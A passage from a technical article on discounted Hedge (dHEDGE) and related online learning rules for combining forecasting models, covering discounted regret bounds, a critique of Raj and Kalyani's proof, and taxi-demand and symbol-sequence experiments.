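| 0.00033 | With α = 0.99, the weights adapted to the first change faster than with α = 0.9 and the smaller constant. They also varied much more in stable periods. |

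The failure with c = 0 comes from rounding. Once the computer rounds a weight to zero, it stays at zero whatever power it is raised to, and the formula for the discounted loss no longer holds. A forecaster can avoid this by storing the discounted losses and computing the weights from them after subtracting the smallest loss from each. Bernaciak and Griffin similarly suggest that calculating with logarithms would remove at least part of the need for c.

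A larger c speeds up the response in a different way, by raising the minimum weight so that no model can fall far enough behind to need a long recovery. With c = 0.00033, a model can't fall much below one three-thousandth of the leader's weight. In dHEDGE with losses between 0 and 1 and moderate settings, the limit on the ratio of weights already prevents long recoveries. In the example with γ = 0.95, that limit is 16 to 1, so adding such a small constant would change almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about a million to one, and the constant would shorten the recovery.

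### Comparison with a sliding window

An alternative to discounting is to add up only the losses of the last W steps. Raftery and colleagues describe forgetting as roughly comparable to such a window, with W equal to the effective memory. In the switching example, a window of 20 steps gives the same limit as γ = 0.95, since 20 × 0.2 = 4.

The window reacts faster than dHEDGE. Each step after the swap removes an old loss and adds a new one, so the lead falls by 0.4 per step and disappears after 10 steps instead of 14. After 20 steps the window contains no losses from before the swap, while B's weight under dHEDGE has reached only 0.69.

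But the window is also noisier, because it weights the last 20 losses equally and ignores the rest. With the fluctuations assumed earlier, the worse expert comes out ahead by chance 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for dHEDGE. A window must cover 39 steps to rank the experts as reliably as γ = 0.95 does, and it then takes 20 steps to recover from the swap. At equal reliability, discounting therefore recovers faster in this example.

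A window can also change the weights when no expert has a new loss. With a 20-step window and β = 0.5, if one expert had a single loss of 1 and the others had none, its weight relative to theirs doubles when that loss drops out. In dHEDGE, the same loss fades by 5% per step. The window also has to store W losses per expert, though this takes negligible memory for a handful of models.

A loss's influence could also fade on other schedules, such as in proportion to one over its age. Chernov and Zhdanov point out that exponential discounting is the only schedule based on age alone that lets the forecaster update a single running total. With any other such schedule, the forecaster has to keep the past losses and reweight them at every step.

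## What is proved about discounted weights

The guarantee for plain Hedge compares its total loss with that of the best single expert over the whole run. dHEDGE discounts past losses so that most of the run has little effect on its weights, so Raj and Kalyani evaluate it with a measure that discounts past losses at the same rate.

### Discounted regret

After N steps, the discounted regret against one expert is

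sum over n from 1 to N of γ^(N−n) × (combination's loss in step n − expert's loss in step n).

The combination's discounted regret is this sum for the expert with the smallest discounted loss. With γ = 1 it is ordinary regret.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and a combination matches the best expert for a long time, then loses 0.2 more than the expert in each of five steps. The ordinary regret is then 1.0 and the discounted regret is 0.90. If the combination matches the expert again for the next 20 steps, the ordinary regret stays at 1.0, but the discounted regret falls to 0.32.

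With losses between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted loss is (1−γ^N)/(1−γ), which approaches the effective memory, 1/(1−γ), as N grows. For γ = 0.95 this limit is 20, so a bound on discounted regret has to be well below 20 to be useful. Dividing the bound by 20 gives a bound on the average excess loss per step, with recent steps weighted most heavily.

Discounted regret also lags behind changes in the series. In the earlier example where experts A and B swap loss rates, A still has the smaller discounted loss for 13 steps after the swap. During those steps, low discounted regret only means having a discounted loss close to A's, even though A is now the worse expert.

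### Raj and Kalyani's bound

For equal starting weights, Raj and Kalyani state that

discounted regret ≤ √(2 ln K × (1−γ^N)/(1−γ)) + ln K,

with the learning factor set to

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln K × (1−γ)/(1−γ^N))).

The proof starts from Freund and Schapire's bound, with discounted losses in place of total losses, and sets β for the largest possible discounted loss. For three experts, γ = 0.95 and a long run, β is 0.75 and the discounted loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 7.7, or 0.39 per step.

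With strong discounting, the bound is useless. For two experts and γ = 0.1, it is 1.9, but no forecaster can have a discounted loss above 1.1.

### The step that needs an ordering

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, as Freund and Schapire's does. It is sound for the last step, where the sum shrinks by a factor that depends on the combination's loss. The difficulty is in the earlier steps, because each later update raises the old weights to the power γ again. For the step m steps before the last, the proof uses an average of the experts' losses with weights proportional to w^(γ^(m+1)), but the forecaster used weights proportional to w^γ. The average in the proof is therefore for a more evenly weighted combination than the one the forecaster used.

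To replace this average with the combination's actual loss, Raj and Kalyani need the flatter combination's loss to be at least as large. They show that it is if the experts with larger weights had smaller losses in that step, because flattening then moves weight towards experts with larger losses.

In the earlier swap example, A has 16 times B's weight. The table compares the actual combination with the flattened one that the proof would use 20 steps later.

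| | Losses of A and B | Actual combination's loss | Flattened combination's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the swap | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Just after the swap | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

After the swap, the inequality is reversed until B overtakes A. The proof therefore fails when the best expert changes, which is the situation dHEDGE was designed for. It can also fail without a lasting change, because a single bad hour for the leader breaks the ordering.

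Raj and Kalyani call these assumptions strict. They report that their results held in experiments where the ordering did not always hold, and suggest that the analysis may apply more widely. These experiments are weak support for the theorem, since a worst-case bound this loose would hold on most real data even if it were false in general. They also say their experiments suggest that a tighter bound may be possible.

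### A proof without the ordering

A better bound holds for the same update with no assumption about the order of the losses. The proof makes new losses larger instead of making old ones smaller. Chernov and Zhdanov explain this with a forecaster who pays for each mistake in apples while the price of apples keeps rising. The money already spent stays the same, but it buys fewer apples as the price rises.

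Raj and Kalyani's forecast weights for step n are exactly those of ordinary Hedge with each loss ℓₙ replaced by ℓₙ/γ^n and a learning rate of ηγ^n. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 1 counts as 1.05 in the first step and as 169 in the hundredth, and the learning rate shrinks as fast as these scaled losses grow.

Ordinary Hedge with a rate that never rises has a standard bound, the same one that gave the decreasing rate its guarantee in the section on the learning factor:

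regret ≤ (ln K)/(last rate) + sum over the steps of rate × (range of the losses)²/8.

The range in step n is at most 1/γ^n. Putting this in and multiplying both sides by γ^N, to return to today's prices, gives

discounted regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η/(8(1−γ)).

The best rate is η = √(8(1−γ) ln K), for which

discounted regret ≤ √(ln K / (2(1−γ))).

Al-baghdadi, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2022) prove this result directly in *Online Portfolio Hedging with the Weak Aggregating Algorithm*. Their proof uses only one property of the flattening, which is that raising several numbers to the power γ and then averaging them gives at most the result of averaging them first and then raising the average to the power γ. For the weights 1 and 0.25 and γ = 0.5, the first calculation gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.79. The inequality does not involve the losses of the coming step, so it holds whichever expert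 is about to do badly.

For three experts and γ = 0.95, setting β to 0.52 gives a bound of 3.3, less than half of Raj and Kalyani's 7.7. With their β of 0.75, the new argument gives 4.6, so their theorem is true in this case, although their proof covers only part of it.

The formula is the tuned Hedge bound, √(T ln K / 2), with the effective memory in place of T. With γ = 0.95, a forecaster gets the same guarantee as a 20-step run of plain Hedge, however long the actual run is.

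For two experts and γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.62. This is below the largest possible loss of 1.1, but it isn't useful because equal weights already guarantee a discounted regret of at most 0.56. With two experts, the equally weighted average loses at most half a point more per round than the better expert. For three experts and γ = 0.95, the bound is 3.3 and the corresponding limit for equal weights is 13.3, so the bound is a real improvement.

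### Changing discounts and squared error

Chernov and Zhdanov proved a bound of √(ln K / (1−γ)) in 2010 without an ordering assumption. It is about 1.4 times as large as the bound that needs the assumption, or 4.7 in the running example, but their rule lets γ change from step to step, for instance when a forecaster applies a mild restart at the start of a lockdown. The rule sets its learning rate from the discounts so far, so the forecaster doesn't need to know later ones in advance.

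A much stronger bound holds for losses with enough curvature, such as squared error in a known range. It is (ln K)/η, as in plain Hedge, for any value of γ. With η = 1/2 and forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound is 2.2 for three experts.

| γ | Largest discounted loss | Raj and Kalyani | Chernov and Zhdanov | Al-baghdadi and colleagues | Squared error, η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
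| 0.9 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16 | 10 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 48 | 33 | 23 | 2.2 |

The squared-error guarantee is less impressive in real units. For the town's demand, the bound is still 352,000 MW², but it is spread over the effective memory instead of the whole run. With γ = 0.99 that is 3,516 MW² per step, so if the best model's recent root mean square error is 30 MW, the combination's could be as high as 66 MW. With γ = 0.999 it would be at most 35 MW.

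### Freund and Hsu's weights

Freund and Hsu took a different route in 2008. Their rule, NormalHedge, doesn't use an expert's loss by itself. It uses R, the combination's discounted regret against that expert, measured in gains between −1 and 1:

weight = R × e^((1−γ)R²/8) if R is positive, and 0 otherwise.

If every weight is zero, the forecaster uses equal weights. With γ = 0.9995 and regrets of 50, 20 and −10 against three experts, the normalised weights are 0.74, 0.26 and 0. An expert whose discounted record is worse than the combination's gets no weight, whereas dHEDGE would still give it a little. The expert regains weight as soon as its record is better than the combination's.

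Freund and Hsu prove that R is at most √(8 ln(2.32K)/(1−γ)) when the effective memory is long enough. With three experts, it must exceed about 1,550 steps, or 65 days of hourly data. A forecaster can still run the rule with γ = 0.95, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The rule has no learning rate to tune, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the number of experts. For three experts, the bound is about 2.7 times as large as dHEDGE's on the same scale.

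Freund and Hsu's simulations had 1,000 experts, with a new group of good ones every 1,000 steps. NormalHedge beat discounted Hedge when the good experts were numerous and clearly better than the rest. A more aggressive version, for which they had no proof, did best in every simulation. The comparison somewhat favours NormalHedge, because they ran Hedge with half the learning rate their formula recommends.

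That formula comes from a short proof for discounted Hedge in the same paper. The proof has the same gap as Raj and Kalyani's, since it replaces the weights the forecaster used with flattened ones as if the two were equal. For the running example, the formula would give a bound of 2.4, lower than the 3.3 above, but the proof does not establish that bound.

### A cost that doesn't fade

The guaranteed regret per step shrinks towards zero under plain Hedge as the run gets longer, but stays constant under a fixed γ. For three experts and γ = 0.95, the bound on average excess loss is 0.17 per step however long the run, because the weights depend on roughly the last 20 losses.

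No rule can eliminate discounted regret in the worst case. Gokcesu and Kozat (2022), in *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice*, prove a lower bound on regret for losses whose size changes over time. For the growing losses above, again with three experts and γ = 0.95, the bound implies that every rule has a discounted regret of at least 1.1 on some sequence. This regret comes from luck, as in the earlier coin-tossing argument, but here over the last 20 steps.

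On a series whose best expert never changes, the fixed γ only hurts. The discounted regrets at each step add up to a bound on ordinary regret of about 1,455 over a year of hourly forecasts, compared with a bound of 69 for tuned plain Hedge. Actual regret is usually much smaller than either bound, but dHEDGE's regret keeps growing with the length of the run, as in the earlier example with a steady gap between two experts, while plain Hedge's levels off.

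A forecaster could raise γ towards 1 during the run to reduce the extra loss per step, but the rule would then become slower to respond to a change, like plain Hedge.

Al-baghdadi and colleagues' experiments show both sides of this. Their experts were 100 strategies for limiting a currency dealer's risk, run on hourly data from February 2014 to June 2017. Each combination's score was its total profit divided by its largest fall from a previous peak, so higher is better. The loss used to set the weights was either the negative of the profit or a cautious version that counted profits at half their value.

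| Currency pair | Plain loss: γ = 1 | Plain loss: γ = 0.95 | Cautious loss: γ = 1 | Cautious loss: γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro/dollar | 0.58 | 1.64 | 0.96 | 3.17 |
| Pound/dollar | 0.11 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.61 |
| Euro/pound | 3.08 | 2.71 | 3.68 | 2.57 |

Discounting helped for euro/dollar, where no strategy stayed ahead for long, and hurt for euro/pound. Al-baghdadi and colleagues suggest that it is less useful when a clear trend keeps the same group of strategies ahead. Three currency pairs are too few to settle that, and the pound/dollar results depend on the loss used to set the weights.

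### From discounted regret to a changing best expert

Discounted regret compares the combination with one expert at a time, but a forecaster usually wants to know how much dHEDGE loses against a sequence of experts, such as "A until hour 360, then B". If a discounted regret bound holds at every step, as it does for dHEDGE, it can be converted into a bound on regret against such a sequence. A bound that holds only at the end of a run is not enough, because low discounted regret at the end doesn't show how well the combination did in the middle. *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (2024) calls the two kinds of regret incomparable.

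*Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (Ahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for converting discounted regret to ordinary regret. The regret in a single step is the current discounted regret minus γ times the discounted regret one step earlier. Summing this over a run with no switches gives the bound on ordinary regret used above. Each switch adds a term equal to γ times the old expert's lead over the new one in discounted loss. This term is 3.8 in the swap between A and B, and it can never exceed γ/(1−γ) because no lead can exceed the effective memory, 1/(1−γ).

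For m switches in T steps, dHEDGE's regret against the best such sequence is therefore at most

m × γ/(1−γ) + T × √((1−γ) ln K / 2) + γ × √(ln K / (2(1−γ))).

The last term is small. The first is the cost of being slow after a switch, and it grows with the memory. The second is the permanent cost of forgetting, and it shrinks with the memory. The sum is smallest when

effective memory ≈ (T² ln K / (8m²))^(1/3).

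Eight times as many switches thus call for a quarter of the memory. With squared error and η = 1/2, the permanent cost is lower, and the best memory becomes √(2T ln K / m). For three experts over 8,760 hours, the figures are these:

| Switches in the year | Best memory, general loss | γ | Regret bound | Best memory, squared error | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 hours | 0.995 | 668 | 139 hours | 279 |
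| 12 | 42 hours | 0.976 | 1,499 | 40 hours | 951 |
| 52 | 16 hours | 0.936 | 2,406 | 19 hours | 1,951 |

With monthly switches, the general bound allows 0.17 per hour, which is too much for most purposes. If the experts never differ by more than 0.2 in one hour, the forecaster can make the learning rate five times as large. This reduces the bound to a fifth, 0.034 per hour, and leaves the best memory unchanged.

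These memories are probably too short for many real series. The formula assumes that the old leader is as far ahead as possible at each switch, so each switch adds regret in proportion to the memory. If the lead is usually only about the square root of the memory, as when the experts' losses differ mostly by noise, the same calculation gives a best memory proportional to T/m, the average time between switches. Ahn and colleagues find both patterns for a related algorithm, a discounted form of follow-the-leader that they show is closely connected to Adam, a common method for training neural networks. In general, its regret grows as m^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where m is now the total distance that the best decision moves. On better-behaved losses it grows as √(mT), which is the best possible rate.

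The case that discounting is optimal is stronger in regression. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, study a forecaster who fits the coefficients of a linear model while the best coefficients drift. With the right γ, regret grows as √(T × drift), and they prove that no method can do better. The best memory again grows as √(T / drift). Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, give a shorter proof of the same result using growing losses, and extend the method to forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes.

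For switches among a fixed set of experts, though, dHEDGE's guarantee isn't the best available. Gokcesu and Kozat's lower limit for 12 switches in the year is 119, compared with dHEDGE's 1,499. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) reports that Fixed Share, a rule described later, has a regret of order √(mT ln(KT)), or m ln(KT) for losses such as squared error.

### When the number of switches is unknown

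All these formulas need m, which a forecaster rarely knows in advance. The proofs don't directly extend to the obvious remedy, which is to run several copies of dHEDGE with different values of γ and combine them with Hedge. Each copy's guarantee is in terms of its own γ, whereas Hedge compares all the copies by one common loss.

*Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) gets around this for a more general problem, in which the forecaster chooses a point from a continuous set. Its method runs copies of an algorithm, the first with an effective memory of T and each later one with half the memory of the one before. It then combines them using a rule that allows their discount factors to differ. The resulting guarantee covers a whole range of discount factors at once. For a year of hourly data, 14 copies cover memories from 8,760 hours down to about one.

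*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the special rule is unnecessary. Discounted regret against a fixed expert is exactly a weighted average of the ordinary regrets over the last step, the last two steps, the last three and so on. With γ = 0.95, the regret over the last step gets a weight of 5%, the regret over the last two steps gets 4.75%, and the weighted average length of these stretches in a long run is 20 steps. Any method with low regret over every stretch of the run therefore has low discounted regret for every γ, and such methods have existed for years.

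The guarantee is of order √(ln T / (1−γ)), so not knowing γ seems to increase the bound by only a factor of √(ln T). But the constants are large. For a year of hourly data and γ = 0.95, the bound on discounted regret for general convex losses is about 361, while the largest possible discounted loss is only 20. The bound becomes informative only when the largest possible discounted loss exceeds about 6,500. When the memory is short, a forecaster who doesn't know how often the best expert changes still has to choose γ by testing it on past data.

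## dHEDGE tested on taxi demand and symbol sequences

Two teams in one department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras ran the early tests of dHEDGE. Raj and Kalyani applied it to sequences of symbols in 2017, and Davis, Raina and Jagannathan applied it to taxi demand in 2018 and 2019. All three studies report that dHEDGE did about as well as the best method they compared it with, and sometimes better. They give much less evidence on how much discounting contributed to these results.

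### Symbol sequences

In the 2017 study, Raj and Kalyani predicted the next symbol in a sequence, such as the next sensor that someone triggers in a smart home. They used five Markov predictors as experts. A Markov predictor of order k predicts the symbol that has most often followed the last k symbols so far. The orders ran from 0, which ignores the context, to 4. The experts learned while they predicted, so their ranking could change even on a steady sequence. A long context is more informative, but each string of four symbols is rare at first.

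The loss was 0 for a correct symbol and 1 for a wrong one, regardless of the probabilities behind the prediction. In Raj and Kalyani's example, a predictor gives the symbols b, d, c and a probabilities of 0.346, 0.340, 0.311 and 0.003, so it predicts b. If d comes next, its loss is 1, the same as for an expert that had given d a probability of 0.

The combination averaged the experts' probabilities by weight and predicted the most probable symbol. This can give a different prediction from picking the expert with the largest weight. Suppose an expert with weight 0.5 assigns 55% to symbol "a" and 45% to symbol "b", while two others, with weights 0.3 and 0.2, assign 90% and 80% to "b". Picking the first expert predicts "a", but the weighted average gives "b" a probability of 65.5%. The theorem doesn't cover the error rate of the mixed prediction, because a loss that counts only hits and misses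 isn't convex.

Raj and Kalyani used four data sets:

- 95 sequences from a study of mobile-phone users
- 9 sequences of activity in buildings
- 350 sequences from a cognitive assessment project
- 210 sequences of transmission settings in a mobile-phone network

The tests compared dHEDGE with six other methods. Four of these (LZ78, Dependency Graphs, LeZi Update and Active LeZi) build a single predictor from past counts. The other two, error-weighted PPM and Adaptive MPP, combine the same kind of Markov experts as dHEDGE but weight them differently.

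The best method differed between data sets. Active LeZi was satisfactory on three data sets and poor on the phone network, where Dependency Graphs eventually did best. dHEDGE was close to the best method on all four. Raj and Kalyani show this with curves of accuracy over time but give no error values, so we can't say more precisely how close it was.

Error-weighted PPM did about as well as dHEDGE, so much of the performance may come from the experts, or simply from combining them. The comparison leaves out plain Hedge and the five individual experts, and Raj and Kalyani don't state which γ they used. The curves therefore don't measure the benefit of discounting or the regret.

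Raj and Kalyani did vary γ, from 0.9 to 1, in a separate check. They trained a Markov model with contexts of six symbols on one person's record, used it to generate artificial sequences, and ran pools of 3, 7 and 11 experts on those sequences, averaging over 100 runs. The loss stayed within their bound every time. But the model that generated the sequences never changed, so the check could not show whether discounting helps after a change.

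### Two ways to divide a city

A taxi company that wants to send empty cabs towards future passengers first has to divide the city into cells. *Taxi demand forecasting* (2018) compares two ways of doing so. For the first, the researchers grouped past bookings around several hundred centres and used Voronoi cells, each containing all the points closer to its centre than to any other. These cells are small where demand is dense and large where it is sparse. The second is a fixed grid of rectangles, which measure 1.2 by 0.6 km in the finest version.

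Each centre had two demand series, one for its Voronoi cell and one for its rectangle, and the researchers fitted classical time-series models to both. The two ways of dividing the city were the experts. The data covered app bookings in Bengaluru and yellow taxis in New York during January and February 2016.

At every step, the procedure was as follows:

1. Average each expert's error over all its cells.
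2. Divide each average by the sum of the two, so that errors of 20 and 30 become losses of 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Update the weights with the dHEDGE rule.
4. Use the division with the larger weight for the whole city in the next step.

The losses in the second step lie between 0 and 1, so one hour with very large errors can't dominate them. But errors of 2 and 3 count as much as errors of 20 and 30, so the rule favours the expert with the smaller relative error, even if its total error is larger.

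The researchers chose β and γ on a separate 24-hour validation set for each of 48 settings, combining four areas (the two cities and two parts of New York), three cell sizes and four time steps. The table gives some of the results. Each error is the average of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome divided by their sum, as a percentage, so 0 is perfect and 100 is the worst possible.

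| Area and number of centres | Time step | Voronoi | Grid | dHEDGE | β, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, 740 | 60 minutes | 17.6 | 21.7 | 17.6 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Bengaluru, 740 | 15 minutes | 37.1 | 40.4 | 36.5 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Bengaluru, 114 | 60 minutes | 6.9 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Bengaluru, 30 | 5 minutes | 10.9 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| New York, 780 | 60 minutes | 15.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |
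| New York, 120 | 30 minutes | 11.0 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| New York, 31 | 30 minutes | 11.2 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |

In Bengaluru, dHEDGE had a lower error than both experts in seven of the twelve settings, the same error as the better one in four, and a slightly higher error in one. In at least six of the 48 settings, it was worse than the best expert by 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the researchers' description of it as never worse is not quite right.

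The ties are weak evidence about discounting. In the hourly Bengaluru test, the Voronoi cells were ahead throughout, so any rule that follows the leader would also have scored 17.6. The 15-minute test is more informative because the grid was better late at night and early in the morning, while the Voronoi cells were better during the day. Plain Hedge kept following the Voronoi cells when the ranking changed, whereas dHEDGE switched quickly. The evidence for this is a plot of one case, which is the only direct comparison with plain Hedge on real data in the three studies. The gain over using Voronoi cells all day was 0.6 points, or 1.6% of the error.

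Another problem with the design is that the two experts forecast different quantities, because each is scored on the demand in its own cells. Larger cells are much easier to forecast. In Bengaluru, the hourly error of the Voronoi forecasts falls from 17.6 with 740 centres to 6.9 with 114 and 5.4 with 30. One division can therefore have the lower error in a given hour partly because its cells are easier to forecast. The researchers divided demand by area, which puts both series in the same unit but doesn't make them equally hard to forecast.

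Making a single choice for the whole city probably wasted some information too. The Voronoi forecasts were better in cells with little demand, while the grid forecasts were at least as good in busy cells. Choosing separately for quiet and busy districts could have used this difference, though each choice would then have been based on fewer observed errors.

### Three neural networks

In *Grids versus Graphs* (2019), Davis and colleagues replaced the classical models with neural networks of a type called LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps. There were three experts:

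- a convolutional LSTM, which treats the grid as an image and looks at each rectangle with its eight neighbours
- a graph LSTM on the Voronoi cells, which uses a list of the cells that touch one another
- a graph LSTM on the grid

The hourly data covered 60 days. Davis and colleagues trained the networks on the first 59 days, holding back a tenth of that data for validation, and tested them on the last day, a Monday. They used the validation data to set the starting weights and again used only the expert with the largest weight. The table gives the root mean square errors.

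| Series | Convolutional, grid | Graph, Voronoi | Graph, grid | dHEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, demand | 2.16 | 4.99 | 6.20 | 2.25 |
| Bengaluru, supply of drivers | 7.73 | 6.15 | 6.79 | 4.61 |
| New York, demand | 36.8 | 6.33 | 48.2 | 6.48 |

In both cities, dHEDGE's demand forecasts were 2% to 4% worse than the best network's. Two of the three experts were very poor in New York, where about 90% of the demand was in and around Manhattan, which left many grid cells almost empty. dHEDGE avoided nearly all of these experts' extra error, although dropping the two networks with the worst validation errors might have done the same.

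For driver supply, the error was 25% below that of the best single network, which is a large gain from only picking among networks. It requires that different networks be far more accurate than the others at different times, and that the selection rule switch between them soon enough to benefit.

The ranking also depended on how Davis and colleagues measured error. By percentage error, the best individual network in New York was the graph LSTM on the grid, at 11.9%, although it had the worst root mean square error of the three. dHEDGE scored 8.9% there, and it had a lower percentage error than any individual network on all three series.

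The values behind these averages vary widely. For driver supply, the standard deviations were 2.73 for dHEDGE and 4.96 for the graph LSTM on Voronoi cells. These mostly reflect differences between parts of the city, so they don't show how reliable the difference between the two methods is. Checking that would require comparing the methods location by location, and over more days.

A single test day contains only 24 hourly decisions. If the best network changed as rarely as the choice did in the 2018 study, each series contained one or two changes, which a rule can handle well by luck. Results from a Monday also provide no evidence about weekends.

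### Why β has no effect on picking

The taxi studies tuned both β and γ, but if all experts start with equal weights, β has no effect on a forecaster who picks the expert with the largest weight. Each weight is proportional to β^D, where D is the expert's discounted loss, so for any β between 0 and 1, the expert with the smallest D has the largest weight.

For example, after one step with losses of 0.4 and 0.6, the better expert's weight is 1.58 times the other's if β = 0.1 and 1.02 times if β = 0.9. Changing β between these values would change a mixture of the two forecasts a lot, but a forecaster who picks the expert with the larger weight would choose the same one either way.

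The taxi studies thus use follow-the-leader on discounted losses. This rule has no protection against the worst case described earlier, in which the current leader always does badly next. The discounted regret bounds from the previous section don't apply to it, because they concern the weighted average of the experts' losses.

This may also explain why β is 0.1 in 40 of the 48 settings in the 2018 results. If every β gives the same picks, a search that starts at 0.1 and keeps the first of several equal results will return 0.1. The other eight values lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and may come from unequal starting weights or from another way of breaking ties. In either case, these values are no guide to choosing β for mixing forecasts, where it matters a great deal.

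When the starting weights are unequal, β affects which expert the rule picks until the effect of those weights has faded. Suppose expert A starts with eight times the weight of expert B, and B's loss is then 0.1 lower than A's every hour. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the rule switches to B after one hour. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, it switches after 29 hours, so a one-day test would end first. Davis and colleagues used unequal starting weights in 2019 but did not publish their β and γ, so readers can't tell for how much of the test day the starting weights determined the choice of expert.

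### A memory of about one step

The choice of γ affects the picks. In 17 of the 48 settings in the 2018 study, γ was 0.1, so the effective memory was 1.1 steps and the latest step had 90% of the influence. In 31 settings, γ was below 0.5, so the latest step had more than half of the influence.

With γ = 0.1, the rule is almost the same as using whichever expert did best at the last step. In the following example, both experts start with equal weights.

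| Hour | Error, Voronoi | Error, grid | Last winner | Pick for the next hour, γ = 0.1 | Pick for the next hour, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | Voronoi | Voronoi | Voronoi |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | Voronoi | Voronoi | Voronoi |
| 3 | 25.2 | 24.8 | Grid | Voronoi | Voronoi |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | Grid | Grid | Voronoi |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | Voronoi | Voronoi | Voronoi |

With γ = 0.1, dHEDGE picks the most recent winner except after the third hour, which was nearly a tie. The grid won that hour by 0.008, less than a tenth of the Voronoi cells' lead in the hour before.

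dHEDGE switched experts 1.5 times a day on average at hourly steps, 3.2 times at half-hourly steps and 8.4 times at 15-minute steps. The researchers say these numbers are low because dHEDGE switches only when one expert has been better for some time. That may be the reason when γ = 0.9, but it can't be when γ = 0.1, because one clear win is then enough to cause a switch. With γ = 0.1, dHEDGE must have switched rarely because the same expert usually won hour after hour.

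A chosen value of 0.1 is weak evidence that a short memory is best. dHEDGE had the same error as the better expert in at least ten of the 17 settings. If one expert leads all day, every γ gives the same picks, so the search may again have kept the first value it tried.

The chosen γ varied with cell size. It was 0.1 in 11 of 16 settings with the smallest cells, and 0.7 or more in 13 of 16 with the largest. Noise may explain the difference. An error averaged over 740 cells is fairly steady, so a single step can show which expert is better. An average over 30 cells or fewer fluctuates more, so it takes several steps to tell the experts apart. This explanation is tentative because each γ was chosen using only 24 hours of validation data.

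### Missing baselines

Several simple methods would have shown what dHEDGE adds in these tests:

- **The last winner.** This needs no parameters and is nearly what the rule does with γ = 0.1. If it had matched dHEDGE, tuning would have been unnecessary.
- **A timetable.** In Bengaluru the ranking changed between night and day, so a forecaster could have fixed the expert for each hour of the day from earlier errors.
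- **Mixing by weight.** Raj and Kalyani mixed and the taxi studies picked, but no study did both with the same experts.
- **The equal average.** *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls simple averaging and model selection "strong baseline approaches", against which a more elaborate combination should prove itself.

The taxi studies left out averages of the forecasts, which is partly justifiable because Voronoi cells and rectangles cover different areas. But two of the three networks in the 2019 study forecast the same grid, so a forecaster could have averaged them. For driver supply in Bengaluru, their errors were 7.73 and 6.79. An equal average of the two would have had an error of about 5.1 if their errors were unrelated, and about 7.3 if they always moved together. dHEDGE's error of 4.61 is lower than either figure, so in this one case it probably did better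 than averaging those two would have.

### What later studies tested

Baier, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea over a longer period in *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems*. They also forecast hourly demand for New York's yellow taxis, in the 20 busiest zones, but their test covered six and a half years, or about 57,000 hours. They used two models and left both unchanged during the test. One was a neural network that used the past day's demand and demand at the same hour in each of the past four weeks. The other repeated the last hour's demand.

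Baier and colleagues switched between a neural network and a simple model whenever the two models' recent error curves crossed. The neural network did better in ordinary times. During a blizzard in January 2015, a travel ban brought taxi demand close to zero for hours. A forecast based on normal Tuesdays was useless then, while the simple model was wrong only until the next count came in. They report that switching was significantly more accurate than all their baselines, including one that used both models together.

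This test is better evidence for picking a model by its recent errors than the taxi tests with dHEDGE, because it was much longer and its two models forecast the same zones. It also shows that picking suits cases where one model is badly wrong for a few hours, since giving that model even a moderate weight spoils a mixture. But the selection rule was not dHEDGE, and the method was designed for sudden changes. Baier and colleagues did not expect it to handle the slow loss of passengers to Uber, which required retraining the models.

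Ballarin and colleagues included the equal average in their comparison on United States growth, described earlier. Follow-the-leader, which picks one network without discounting, beat it in 14 of the 16 pools of networks. In the other two, follow-the-leader had relative errors of 0.907 and 0.896, against 0.741 and 0.826 for the equal average. AdaHedge, which mixes, beat the equal average in all 16, so picking was often very good there but less dependable than mixing. Ballarin and colleagues also tried a form of forgetting, with weights inversely proportional to each network's squared error over a recent window. This barely helped, with an average relative error of 0.789 compared with 0.806 for equal weights.

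Luca Attolico's study of Singapore, *Opening the Black Box*, also compares exponential weights with two baselines that the taxi tests lacked, an equal average and an average weighted by inverse errors, using the same models in each. But the three rules differ in more than how they treat old errors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discounting.

Al-baghdadi and colleagues isolated that effect in their currency experiments by running the same rule with γ = 1 and γ = 0.95, and the result differed between currency pairs. Lee and colleagues mix forecasts instead of picking one, and they use two sets of weights, which avoids relying on one short memory. None of these later studies tested the rule from the taxi papers, so it is still unknown whether picking by discounted loss does better than using the last winner.

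## Other ways to follow a changing best model

With a fixed discount, old losses fade at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A forecaster who expects long calm periods and sudden breaks would prefer a long memory during the calm and a short one just after a break. Several other rules come closer to this behavior. The oldest leaves Hedge's update unchanged and adds one step after it.

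### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the rule known as Fixed Share. At each step the forecaster does two things:

1. Multiply each weight by β^loss and normalise, as in Hedge.
2. Take a fraction α of every weight and divide the total equally among all K experts.

The second step gives

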